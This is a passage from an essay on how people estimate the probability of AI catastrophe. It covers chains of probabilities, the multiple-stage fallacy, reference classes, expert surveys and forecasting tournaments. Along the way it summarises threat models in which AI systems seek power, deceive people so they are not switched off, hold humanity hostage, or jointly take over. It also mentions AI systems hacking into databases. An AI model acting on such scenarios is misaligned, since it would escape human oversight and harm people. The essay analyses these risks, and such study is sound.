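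A reader worried that the method would give substantial odds to any outlandish claim that people knew little about. Nielsen replied with the example of Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, placing it in orbit around Saturn. Few spacecraft have gone there, and engineers control their weight so tightly that they would notice a teapot on board, so a very low probability is reasonable. This reply works for the teapot, but it makes the whole result depend on Nielsen's judgment that people know too little about AI to justify a probability of 1%.

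In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates replaced single figures with full distributions and arrived at about 1.6%, well below most estimates of this kind. He explained that a chain gives a low answer whenever any one of its inputs is low, and more steps mean more chances for a low input. For example, if there are three steps and each is equally likely to deserve 10% or 90%, there are eight equally likely combinations. Four give a product below 1%, three give 8.1%, and one gives 72.9%.

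The average of the eight is 12.5%, the same result as giving each step its average of 50% and multiplying. So when the uncertainties are independent, spreading out the inputs lowers the typical result without changing the average. A person who can't tell which case is true should bet on the average, but will probably learn later that the right figure was lower. The Uncertain Future gives a simpler example, in which someone who assigns an event a 5% chance should expect, about 19 times in 20, to find out eventually that the right figure was close to zero.

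### Longer chains

The best-known chain comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what having power would do for them. The first three steps are that it becomes feasible to build these systems by 2070, that people have strong reasons to do so, and that it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power than ones that do but are still attractive to use. The last three are that some of the systems in use seek power and cause great damage, that this grows until humanity has permanently lost control, and that the loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5%, and later raised it.

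If the probabilities of six steps multiply to 5%, they average about 61% each. If they averaged 68%, the product would be 10%. Hardly anyone can tell a 61% belief from a 68% one by introspection, and a reader who moves every step a little in the same direction can easily double or halve the total.

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, produced a shorter chain in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by the AI safety researcher Max Harms, goes through it step by step. The blogger listed five ways to escape, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

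- 10% that nobody ever builds an AI able to seize power
- 70% that ordinary training makes such AIs safe enough
- 70% that researchers find some other method that does
- 60% that people catch the AIs misbehaving in time and shut them down
- 20% that the AIs can't defeat humanity anyway

Doom requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 2.6%. The blogger called a 2.6% risk insane, meaning that no sane civilization would accept it, and considered himself a "rosy optimist".

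The steps in *My P(doom) is 3.38%* come from its author's debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Shapira lists eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Unaligned ASI will spare us", and says that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. A year later the same author published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* (2026). He had become less inclined to believe that intelligence brings moral goodness, because AI systems had grown smarter and still hacked into databases. But he was more hopeful that people would stop a rogue AI in time, because a series of alarming but non-catastrophic incidents had got the attention of companies and officials. He put the chance of this at 30%.

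All this moved the product from 37.5% to 42.2%. The published number rose fivefold because he changed how he adjusted that product. In 2025 he had cut it by more than 90% with several corrections, including one for the long history of failed prophecies of doom. In 2026 he decided that most of these corrections had been mistakes and took a weighted average instead, giving 40% weight to his own 42.22% and 60% to the median superforecaster's 0.88% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050. If he had kept the 80% weight that he says he gave the superforecasters the year before, the same formula would have produced 9.1%. The title gives the result to two decimal places, although he calls the 60% weight used to calculate it "largely arbitrary".

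| Chain | What the product measures | Steps | Product | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon | current work saves us | 4 | 7.7% | 53% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | AI kills or disempowers everyone | 5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| Carlsmith | catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 6 | 5% | 61% |
| *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* | doom, before the weighting | 11 | 42% | 92% |

The longest chain has the highest product because its author gave many of the steps probabilities close to 1, and the others did not.

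### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not make estimates like this at all. In March 2016 he described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a person lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a low probability for something that may be quite likely.

His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages, from "Free-for-all" through "Iowa and New Hampshire" to "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5 to the sixth power is 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, gave him about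 75%.

The 2% may not have been foolish, since Trump surprised many people. The 25% is better evidence of a mistake. Silver seems to have estimated the late stages by picturing the weak candidate he saw in August, when he should have pictured one who had already won in the early states. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard even for people who know the theory, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one.

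He found two other problems. First, an event may be able to happen without passing through every stage on the list. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight Silver expected. Second, people prefer middling probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so anyone can push an estimate towards zero by adding stages. The markets' 75% implied roughly 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention, which would have sounded rash coming from a pundit.

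Nielsen's readers ran into this last problem in 2011. One of them suggested adding a step, that the superintelligent machines would care about the physical world and not withdraw into virtual ones. Nielsen answered that this would change nothing, because the product of the two new factors would have to equal the factor they replaced. That is mathematically correct, but the reader pointed out that Nielsen's own standard would give each new factor a range of 20% to 90%, so their product would range from 4% to 81%. The extra step would therefore change his widest range for the Singularity from 0.2–73% to 0.04–66% without any new evidence about machines.

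Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long chain of probabilities to estimate the odds that people frozen after death could one day be revived (cryonics). Kaufman replied in the comments and in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said that all his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because the main one was far likelier, and that he would love cryonics to work. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and how they had turned out, before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. This is only one person's memory, but Yudkowsky offered even less of a track record for avoiding the method altogether.

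Carlsmith accepted that his own report might have the problem, and he added an appendix that made the argument with fewer premises to see whether the answer changed. He also argued that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things would have to be true.

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes, although the blogger had discussed the fallacy and said he was avoiding it. The most persuasive charge is that he didn't condition each step on the earlier ones. The third step, a 70% chance that some other method makes AI safe, applies only in worlds where ordinary training has failed on machines able to seize power. In most of those worlds, the problem is probably harder than the blogger now thinks. If the chance that other methods fail there is 60%, and the chance that nobody shuts the machines down is also 60%, the result triples from 2.6% to 7.8%. He may already have allowed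 for this, but the figures don't show whether he did.

Harms also shows that false modesty about each step can raise an estimate of risk. A 1% risk each year compounds to about 63% over a century, and someone might choose 1% only because a 99% chance of survival seems like a reasonable guess for a year as remote as 2093. Survival requires every year to go right, so small doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the whole century.

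Some chains also include conditions that aren't necessary for the event. Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* offers a "Strange equation" with nine factors, modeled on the Drake equation for the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. Two of the factors are that the AI is unique, with no rivals of its own kind, and that it can deceive people, who would otherwise see what it intended and switch it off. But in Critch and Tsimerman's story two machines take over together, so neither is unique, and a government can send out killer drones without an AI that lies. If every factor is 70%, the equation gives 4% with all nine and 8% without those two.

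The choice of steps can also leave things out. *Are we locked into p(doom)?* describes a probability tree for AI risk that its author worked on with a team. Nearly all its branches concerned the AI's abilities, its goals, and whether anyone could control it. Only two nodes concerned the world in which it would do harm, and both were close to certain.

### Several routes to disaster

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. Harms lists others that the 2.6% estimate leaves out. A person could use an obedient AI to make a plague (the blogger gives misuse a separate 8%). One rogue AI among many safe ones could hold humanity hostage with a weapon. Machines could also gradually displace people by outcompeting them. If any one route is enough, the total probability is 1 minus the probability of avoiding them all. For two independent routes with probabilities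 of 2.6% and 8%, the total is 1 − 0.974 × 0.92, or 10.4%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that this calculation can mislead in the opposite direction. If there are ten independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%. A pessimist who wants a high estimate can keep adding routes as easily as a sceptic can keep adding stages to lower it.

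The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* (2026) shows how much depends on this choice. It accompanies the book *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, credited to Sean Hastings and the AI model Grok 4.2, and compares a pause in AI development with open development. In the pause scenario, work continues in twelve secret laboratories that share nothing. Each has a 38% chance of causing doom, and all twelve must avoid it, so the risk is 1 − 0.62¹² = 99.7%. In the open scenario, there are 24 open laboratories and six secret ones, each with an 8% chance of causing doom. Once any open laboratory learns how to make a safe superintelligence, it tells the rest, and the calculator puts the overall risk at 9.7%.

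The two scenarios differ in both structure and risk per laboratory, so the effect of each needs to be considered separately. If each of the twelve secret laboratories had only an 8% risk of failure, the overall risk of doom would still be 63%. If each kept its 38% risk but one success were enough to save everybody, doom would require all twelve to fail. The probability of that is 0.38¹², or about 0.0009% (one in 110,000), whereas death is nearly certain with the same laboratories and the same risks if all twelve must succeed.

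Grok 4.2 chose the default settings. Visitors can move the sliders or press a button for Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions, but The Uncertain Future warned its users years earlier that people who start from somebody else's defaults usually adjust too little. No slider lets them change the rule that secret laboratories add to the danger while open ones reduce it.

The multiplication also treats the twelve laboratories as independent. Real laboratories hire from the same universities and train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in their common method would affect them all. If they all used exactly the same method and it had a 38% chance of being fatal, they would succeed or fail together, and the risk would be 38% whether the world needed twelve successes or only one. If they split between two unrelated methods, each with the same 38% chance of being fatal, the risk would be 62% if both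 had to work and 14% if only one had to.

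## Estimating from past cases

Most of the probabilities in those chains came from intuition. One way to constrain intuition is to begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply an initial probability. An insurer can't know whether a particular driver will crash next year, but it can estimate the odds from the share of drivers of the same age who crashed last year.

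The driver also belongs to other classes, such as people who own sports cars, and these give different answers. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this problem in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models and an event need not have a single true probability, but the insurer still has to choose a price.

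A further difficulty with superintelligence is that it has never existed. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), there are no historical precedents or even close analogies from which to estimate the danger. Forecasters have tried anyway, first by treating the years without success in building it as evidence.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. An answer of 100% would be rash after only three sunrises. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before any evidence, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in N days, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

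The rule also works for something that has never happened. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The chance of failing m more times in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1). Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

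In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used the rule to estimate the odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. AGI is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. AI research began as a field at Dartmouth in 1956, so by 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The rule therefore gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that it would be achieved in the following 16 years, up to 2036.

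Davidson thought this was too high. Laplace's rule starts from even odds, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The answer also depends on how long each trial lasts, which should make no difference. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

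### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, which he chose using common sense and history. He called the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a probability held before considering further evidence. If the first-year chance is 1 in N, the simplest version of his formula is m/(N + n + m − 1), which is the same as Laplace's when N is 2. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 16/379, or 4.2%.

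He got the 1 in 300 from four reference classes. The one he found most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. This class suggested odds between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. Inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that the figure should be below 1 in 130. Famous mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about 1 in 170 solved each year, but he thought proving one was the least like building AGI.

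The fourth class was a check on the method itself. Scientists are trying to build many transformative technologies, and if the same reasoning predicted that several would arrive within a decade, the first-year chance must be too high. Davidson used this to set a rough upper limit of 1 in 100 on that chance. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

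He then tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more trials, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. After weighting the different versions by intuition and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Those dates are now mainly of historical interest. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become, so another year without AGI can only lower its estimate. If 2026 counts as the seventieth failure, Laplace's rule lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 12%, and Davidson's 1-in-300 version lowers it from 4.2% to 2.6%. Over the same years, AI improved so much that many forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

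Davidson also found that the long failure to build AGI is only weak evidence that it is far away, and this result has held up better. Someone who starts by giving AGI a 1 in 300 chance each year should lower that only to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. To give AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036, someone using this method must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Good's failed guess of 1978 therefore does little to show that such machines are impossible.

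### Past cases of extinction

Davidson's figures cover only arrival. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for classes that could supply a starting probability for human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070. His estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. These are his figures for a fifty-year period:

| Reference class | What he estimated | Range | Weighted mean |
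|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | share that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | chance that one causes extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and germ warfare | chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

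A sixth class, governments and corporations, was used only for a separate estimate of how much of the world's resources AI would control. That estimate ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%, far above the odds of extinction.

The 0.03% and the 4% are averages of the same estimates. The 4% is an arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the largest estimates, while the 0.03% is a geometric mean, which gives the tiny ones much more influence. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001%, for example, is about 5%, and their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Choosing between the 4% and the 0.03% therefore changes the answer more than a hundredfold but adds no information about AI.

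The top of the range comes from what humans did to other large animals. About 67% of megafauna genera, such as mammoths, died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff's headline maximum of 1 in 6 seems to be his 16.5% figure for a machine's first ten years, since his fifty-year maximum is 67%.

Even this one fact can support very different estimates. Other apes are intelligent too, but they have caused no extinctions that he knows of. Averaging over the four genera of great apes lowers the estimate to 17%, and averaging over all 72 genera of primates lowers it to 0.9%. Humans took tens of thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, so a machine that acted at the same pace would do almost nothing in fifty years. If its speed depends on how much it computes, fifty years could be enough for the whole effect.

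No invention in the class of threatening inventions has caused extinction. Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule that puts the chance of extinction at 1/(2 + 2k) after k harmless inventions. Grouping inventions into categories gave him 5%, which corresponds to nine categories, and counting them individually gave 0.6%, which corresponds to 81 inventions. Laplace's own rule would give 1/11, or 9%, for the nine categories. With no extinctions to count, the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting assumption and on what counts as one invention.

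Counting human survival as a success is also a problem, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction. Every observer finds a record without one, whether the risk was low or high. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a reason to distrust low estimates for natural threats. It matters less for recent dangers such as nuclear war, because the record is too short for this to have biased it much.

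Another way to estimate the odds of an event that has never happened is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, on the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's blog, finds 11 events since 1500 that meet its strict definition of a catastrophe, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. The chance is roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity killed, so events that kill 10% happen about once every five centuries. Extending this trend to 100% would give about 0.02% a year, or 1% over fifty years. But no event in the record comes near 100%, and the trend covers catastrophes of every kind, not AI in particular. Freitas-Groff tried a similar extrapolation from deaths caused by AI systems, but he had at most a few dozen incidents, and none of the curves he tried passed a test of fit.

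### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Humans killed off a much larger share of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia (62–80%, by Freitas-Groff's estimate), where they arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia (11–26%), where the animals had lived alongside humans for much longer. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length in late 2008 about whether a superintelligence would arrive just as suddenly. MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, later published their blog posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

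In the history of growth, Hanson counted perhaps four occasions when something started growing much faster than anything before it: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From this pattern, he expected another such transition within about a century. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month instead of about every 15 years. Although he thought the change could be enormous, he expected it to spread through the whole economy. Farming and industry had spread because people copied each other, and no single farm or factory had taken over the world.

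Hanson also cited a small team that tried to improve its own tools. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few big ones. He asked why a self-improving AI should do any better.

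Yudkowsky answered that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, had depended for decades on engineers who thought at human speed. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, the old trend would no longer apply and progress ought to speed up, though he didn't think he could say by how much. In his view, past cases are the best guide when the same causes are still at work. Engelbart's tools had never improved his brain, but a self-improving AI would change the causes themselves.

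Hanson put the chance that his series of growth modes would stop at between one in four and one in two, so he didn't treat the pattern as a law. But he still didn't accept Yudkowsky's alternative, and the two gave it very different odds.

Hanson wrote that he saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and that Yudkowsky seemed to give it more than 10%. When readers asked in the comments what these figures meant, Hanson said his was conditional, which in context means it assumed somebody had built a hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky, asked about the next century, said "Sure, >70%." The 10% was only Hanson's guess at a lower limit for Yudkowsky's estimate, though people might quote it as Yudkowsky's own.

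The two figures may not cover quite the same event, because Yudkowsky gave a time period and Hanson gave a condition. But if the 70% was an overall probability, Yudkowsky's probability under Hanson's condition must have been at least as high, so the gap was at least seventyfold either way. Neither figure is a p(doom), since a sudden superintelligence could be friendly. Hanson's condition is also outdated. He expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, and Yudkowsky thought direct programming more likely, but the leading systems of 2026 learn most of their abilities from training.

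### Choosing the class

Later, a LessWrong reader called taw compared belief in the Singularity to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which is a much less favorable reference class. Those beliefs, according to taw, had a success rate of 0%. Other readers objected that people who expected the world to stay the same had also been wrong every time. That doesn't show that a Singularity is likely, because the world can change a great deal without one.

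*Memetic Judo #1* calls the version of this argument about doomsday prophets valid but weak. By Laplace's rule, if 200 people have predicted the end of the world and all were wrong, the next prophet has a 1/202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%, provided nothing else distinguishes that prediction from the rest. And since nobody survives to record a correct prediction of extinction, living people can only observe a 0% success rate, however good the prophets are.

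Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he compares taw's class with Hanson's and adds his own, which consists of the beginning of life and the beginning of human design. From that class, he could conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

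He contrasts this with a case where the method works. Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said 1 day before the deadline. Here the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, like balls from the same barrel. AI doesn't resemble farming nearly as closely as one student essay resembles another.

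Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to stop the discussion. He thought the real question was which concepts had proved reliable. Economists had tested theirs on many events, so he wanted to see how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for other people before trusting forecasts based on them. This is fair, but a concept's good record on ordinary economic growth doesn't show that it will work for a machine that can do economists' work.

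The dispute predates their debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 exchange on a futurists' mailing list, one writer suggested collecting every prediction of a supposedly unprecedented event and counting how many came true. Another replied that if the right class of past cases isn't obvious, nobody can make one up and still claim the authority of the method. People could at least carry out the first proposal, though they would have to decide which predictions were strange enough to include.

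In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says a proper reference class has many cases that are closely similar, and he calls anything looser an analogy. He accepts Davidson's four classes as an example of the proper method. By the same standard, the killing of the megafauna is closer to an analogy, because humans did all of it and the many victims are therefore evidence only about humans.

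An analogy can still help if the same causes apply in both cases. Humans killed other animals through hunting, disease and the use of their land. A machine wouldn't need to eat people, but Freitas-Groff argues that these are all cases of a species expanding without regard for its neighbors, which is what people fear from AI. However, people will design the machine, whereas the animals had no part in designing humans. How much this lowers the risk depends on whether anyone can make an AI friendly, which can't be determined from what happened to the megafauna.

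The lowest and highest classes also apply to different questions. A record of failed prophecies is mainly a reason to doubt that the predicted machine will arrive, while the fate of the megafauna is about what might happen if it does. Somebody could accept both, using the first to estimate the chance of arrival and the second to estimate the chance of extinction after it.

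## Asking experts and forecasters

Choosing a reference class takes judgment, and so does choosing each number in a chain of probabilities. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect that judgment from many people at once. The results show what a group believes and how much its members disagree, but not whether the group is right, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check anyone's forecasts against. Disputes about these figures are therefore mostly about who answered, exactly what they were asked, and how well they have predicted other things.

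### The survey of AI researchers

In 2007 the commenter "Utilitarian" offered on Carrico's blog to pay for a professional survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has since led four such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually quote the 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

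The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of three versions of this question at random.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause the disaster | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
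| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In the first row, the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers in that row ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The median answer was 5%, but many researchers gave very different figures, so "experts say 5%" is a poor summary.

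In another question, nearly all respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Across all four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

### How wording moves the numbers

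Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so a disaster from that cause can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind. But the researchers who got the narrower question gave a median twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 points, which is more than chance would normally produce between random groups of this size, and the 2022 round had the same pattern. Each researcher saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the two groups' answers. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that an added detail can make an event seem more likely even though it makes the event less likely, and "inability to control" may be such a detail.

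The conditional question also produced an odd result, because assuming that the machines exist should, if anything, raise the odds of disaster, but the mean estimate was 9%, lower than the 16.2% given without that assumption. People probably gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to four others.

The forecast dates varied even more with how the question was asked. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. The even-odds date for tasks was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities.

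The most extreme case comes from a different study, in which the organizers of a forecasting tournament asked college graduates about the chance of extinction from AI in two ways. Some graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others', roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

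Grace addresses this problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Rounding is unlikely to explain an answer of 5, and even less likely to explain all the answers of 20 or 50. This argument is less effective against the worry that some people have no stable number in mind and take one from whatever scale they are shown. Researchers with mathematical training and settled views are presumably less prone to this than the public, but the tournament's organizers did not run the same experiment on experts.

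Grace and colleagues are frank that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. They cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly, and they point out that when answers differ this much, few of them can be close to the truth. One of the survey's forecasts already looks far too slow. It gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals after about 22 years. Three years later, in October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts produced by AI, which Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

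### Who answers

A survey can also mislead if worried people are keener to take part, and this effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI nearly the same question that Grace's researchers had answered. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but most of the gap between the two groups surely comes from who chooses to spend an evening on the subject.

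Grace invited everyone on a list and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so the survey should have attracted a much more typical group of respondents. But some people still dropped out because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

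How many Dietterichs were there? Probably not enough to change the median. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, according to AI Impacts, and 95% of those who answered one reached the end. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Alarm can't have been their reason for taking part. (Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of the heavy thinkers put extremely bad outcomes above 10%, but another of their tables has a median of 5% for apparently the same people on the same question, and both can't be right.)

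None of this applies to the 85% who never replied. The most cautious reading is to count only the people who did. On that reading, at least 7.5% of the researchers contacted, half of the 15% who replied, would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. That is a much weaker claim than the headline, but it still refutes the idea that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. Grace regards refuting that idea as one of the survey's main uses.

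Many AI researchers have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). A worried reader will conclude that they underestimate a danger they haven't studied, while a sceptic will say that the people who study it believed in it before they started. Both could be true, and surveying more researchers wouldn't show whether either is.

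### The 2022 tournament

One way around the problem is to include people who are good at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. Some of the experts specialized in a single danger, such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others studied existential risk in general.

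The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons, and its members could revise their forecasts. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to pay participants for accuracy, the organizers also rewarded them for predicting what the others would forecast.

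The median general existential-risk expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 4.75%, compared with 3% for the median AI specialist and 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For extinction from any cause, the experts gave a 6% chance and the superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

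According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that months of argument would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and lead both groups to converge on good predictions. The groups did not converge, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer.

Participants who commented on the announcement mostly complained about the conditions, so the results don't necessarily show that people are stubborn about doom. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning had faded from memory. Teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had never had a really good disagreement in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up a call. About half the experts (51%) dropped out before the end, compared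 with 19% of the superforecasters, so many teams can't have had much debate.

A deeper reason may be that the two sides disagreed about little that anyone could check. The forecasters most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, which graphs of recent progress can't settle.

The experts also had closer ties to effective altruism, a movement that has treated AI as a leading danger for years. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high odds for AI also tended to give high odds for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. These findings don't show which group's estimates need correcting. A community can be worried because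 its members copy each other, or because worried people joined it after looking into the matter.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the world had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the institute scored them. On AI, both groups had expected much less than happened. These are the probabilities they had given to the actual results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

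| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The group that was more worried about AI was also less wrong about it, but results on the other questions weaken the case for trusting its extinction figure more for that reason. Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On green technology the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide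 machines would capture from the air was nearly twice the superforecasters', and the real amount was close to nothing. Experts may simply expect their own subject to move fast, as AI did.

The institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, whether from AI or anything else. Individual forecasters did far better than the educated public but failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

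I think the AI misses still bear on one part of the 0.38%.

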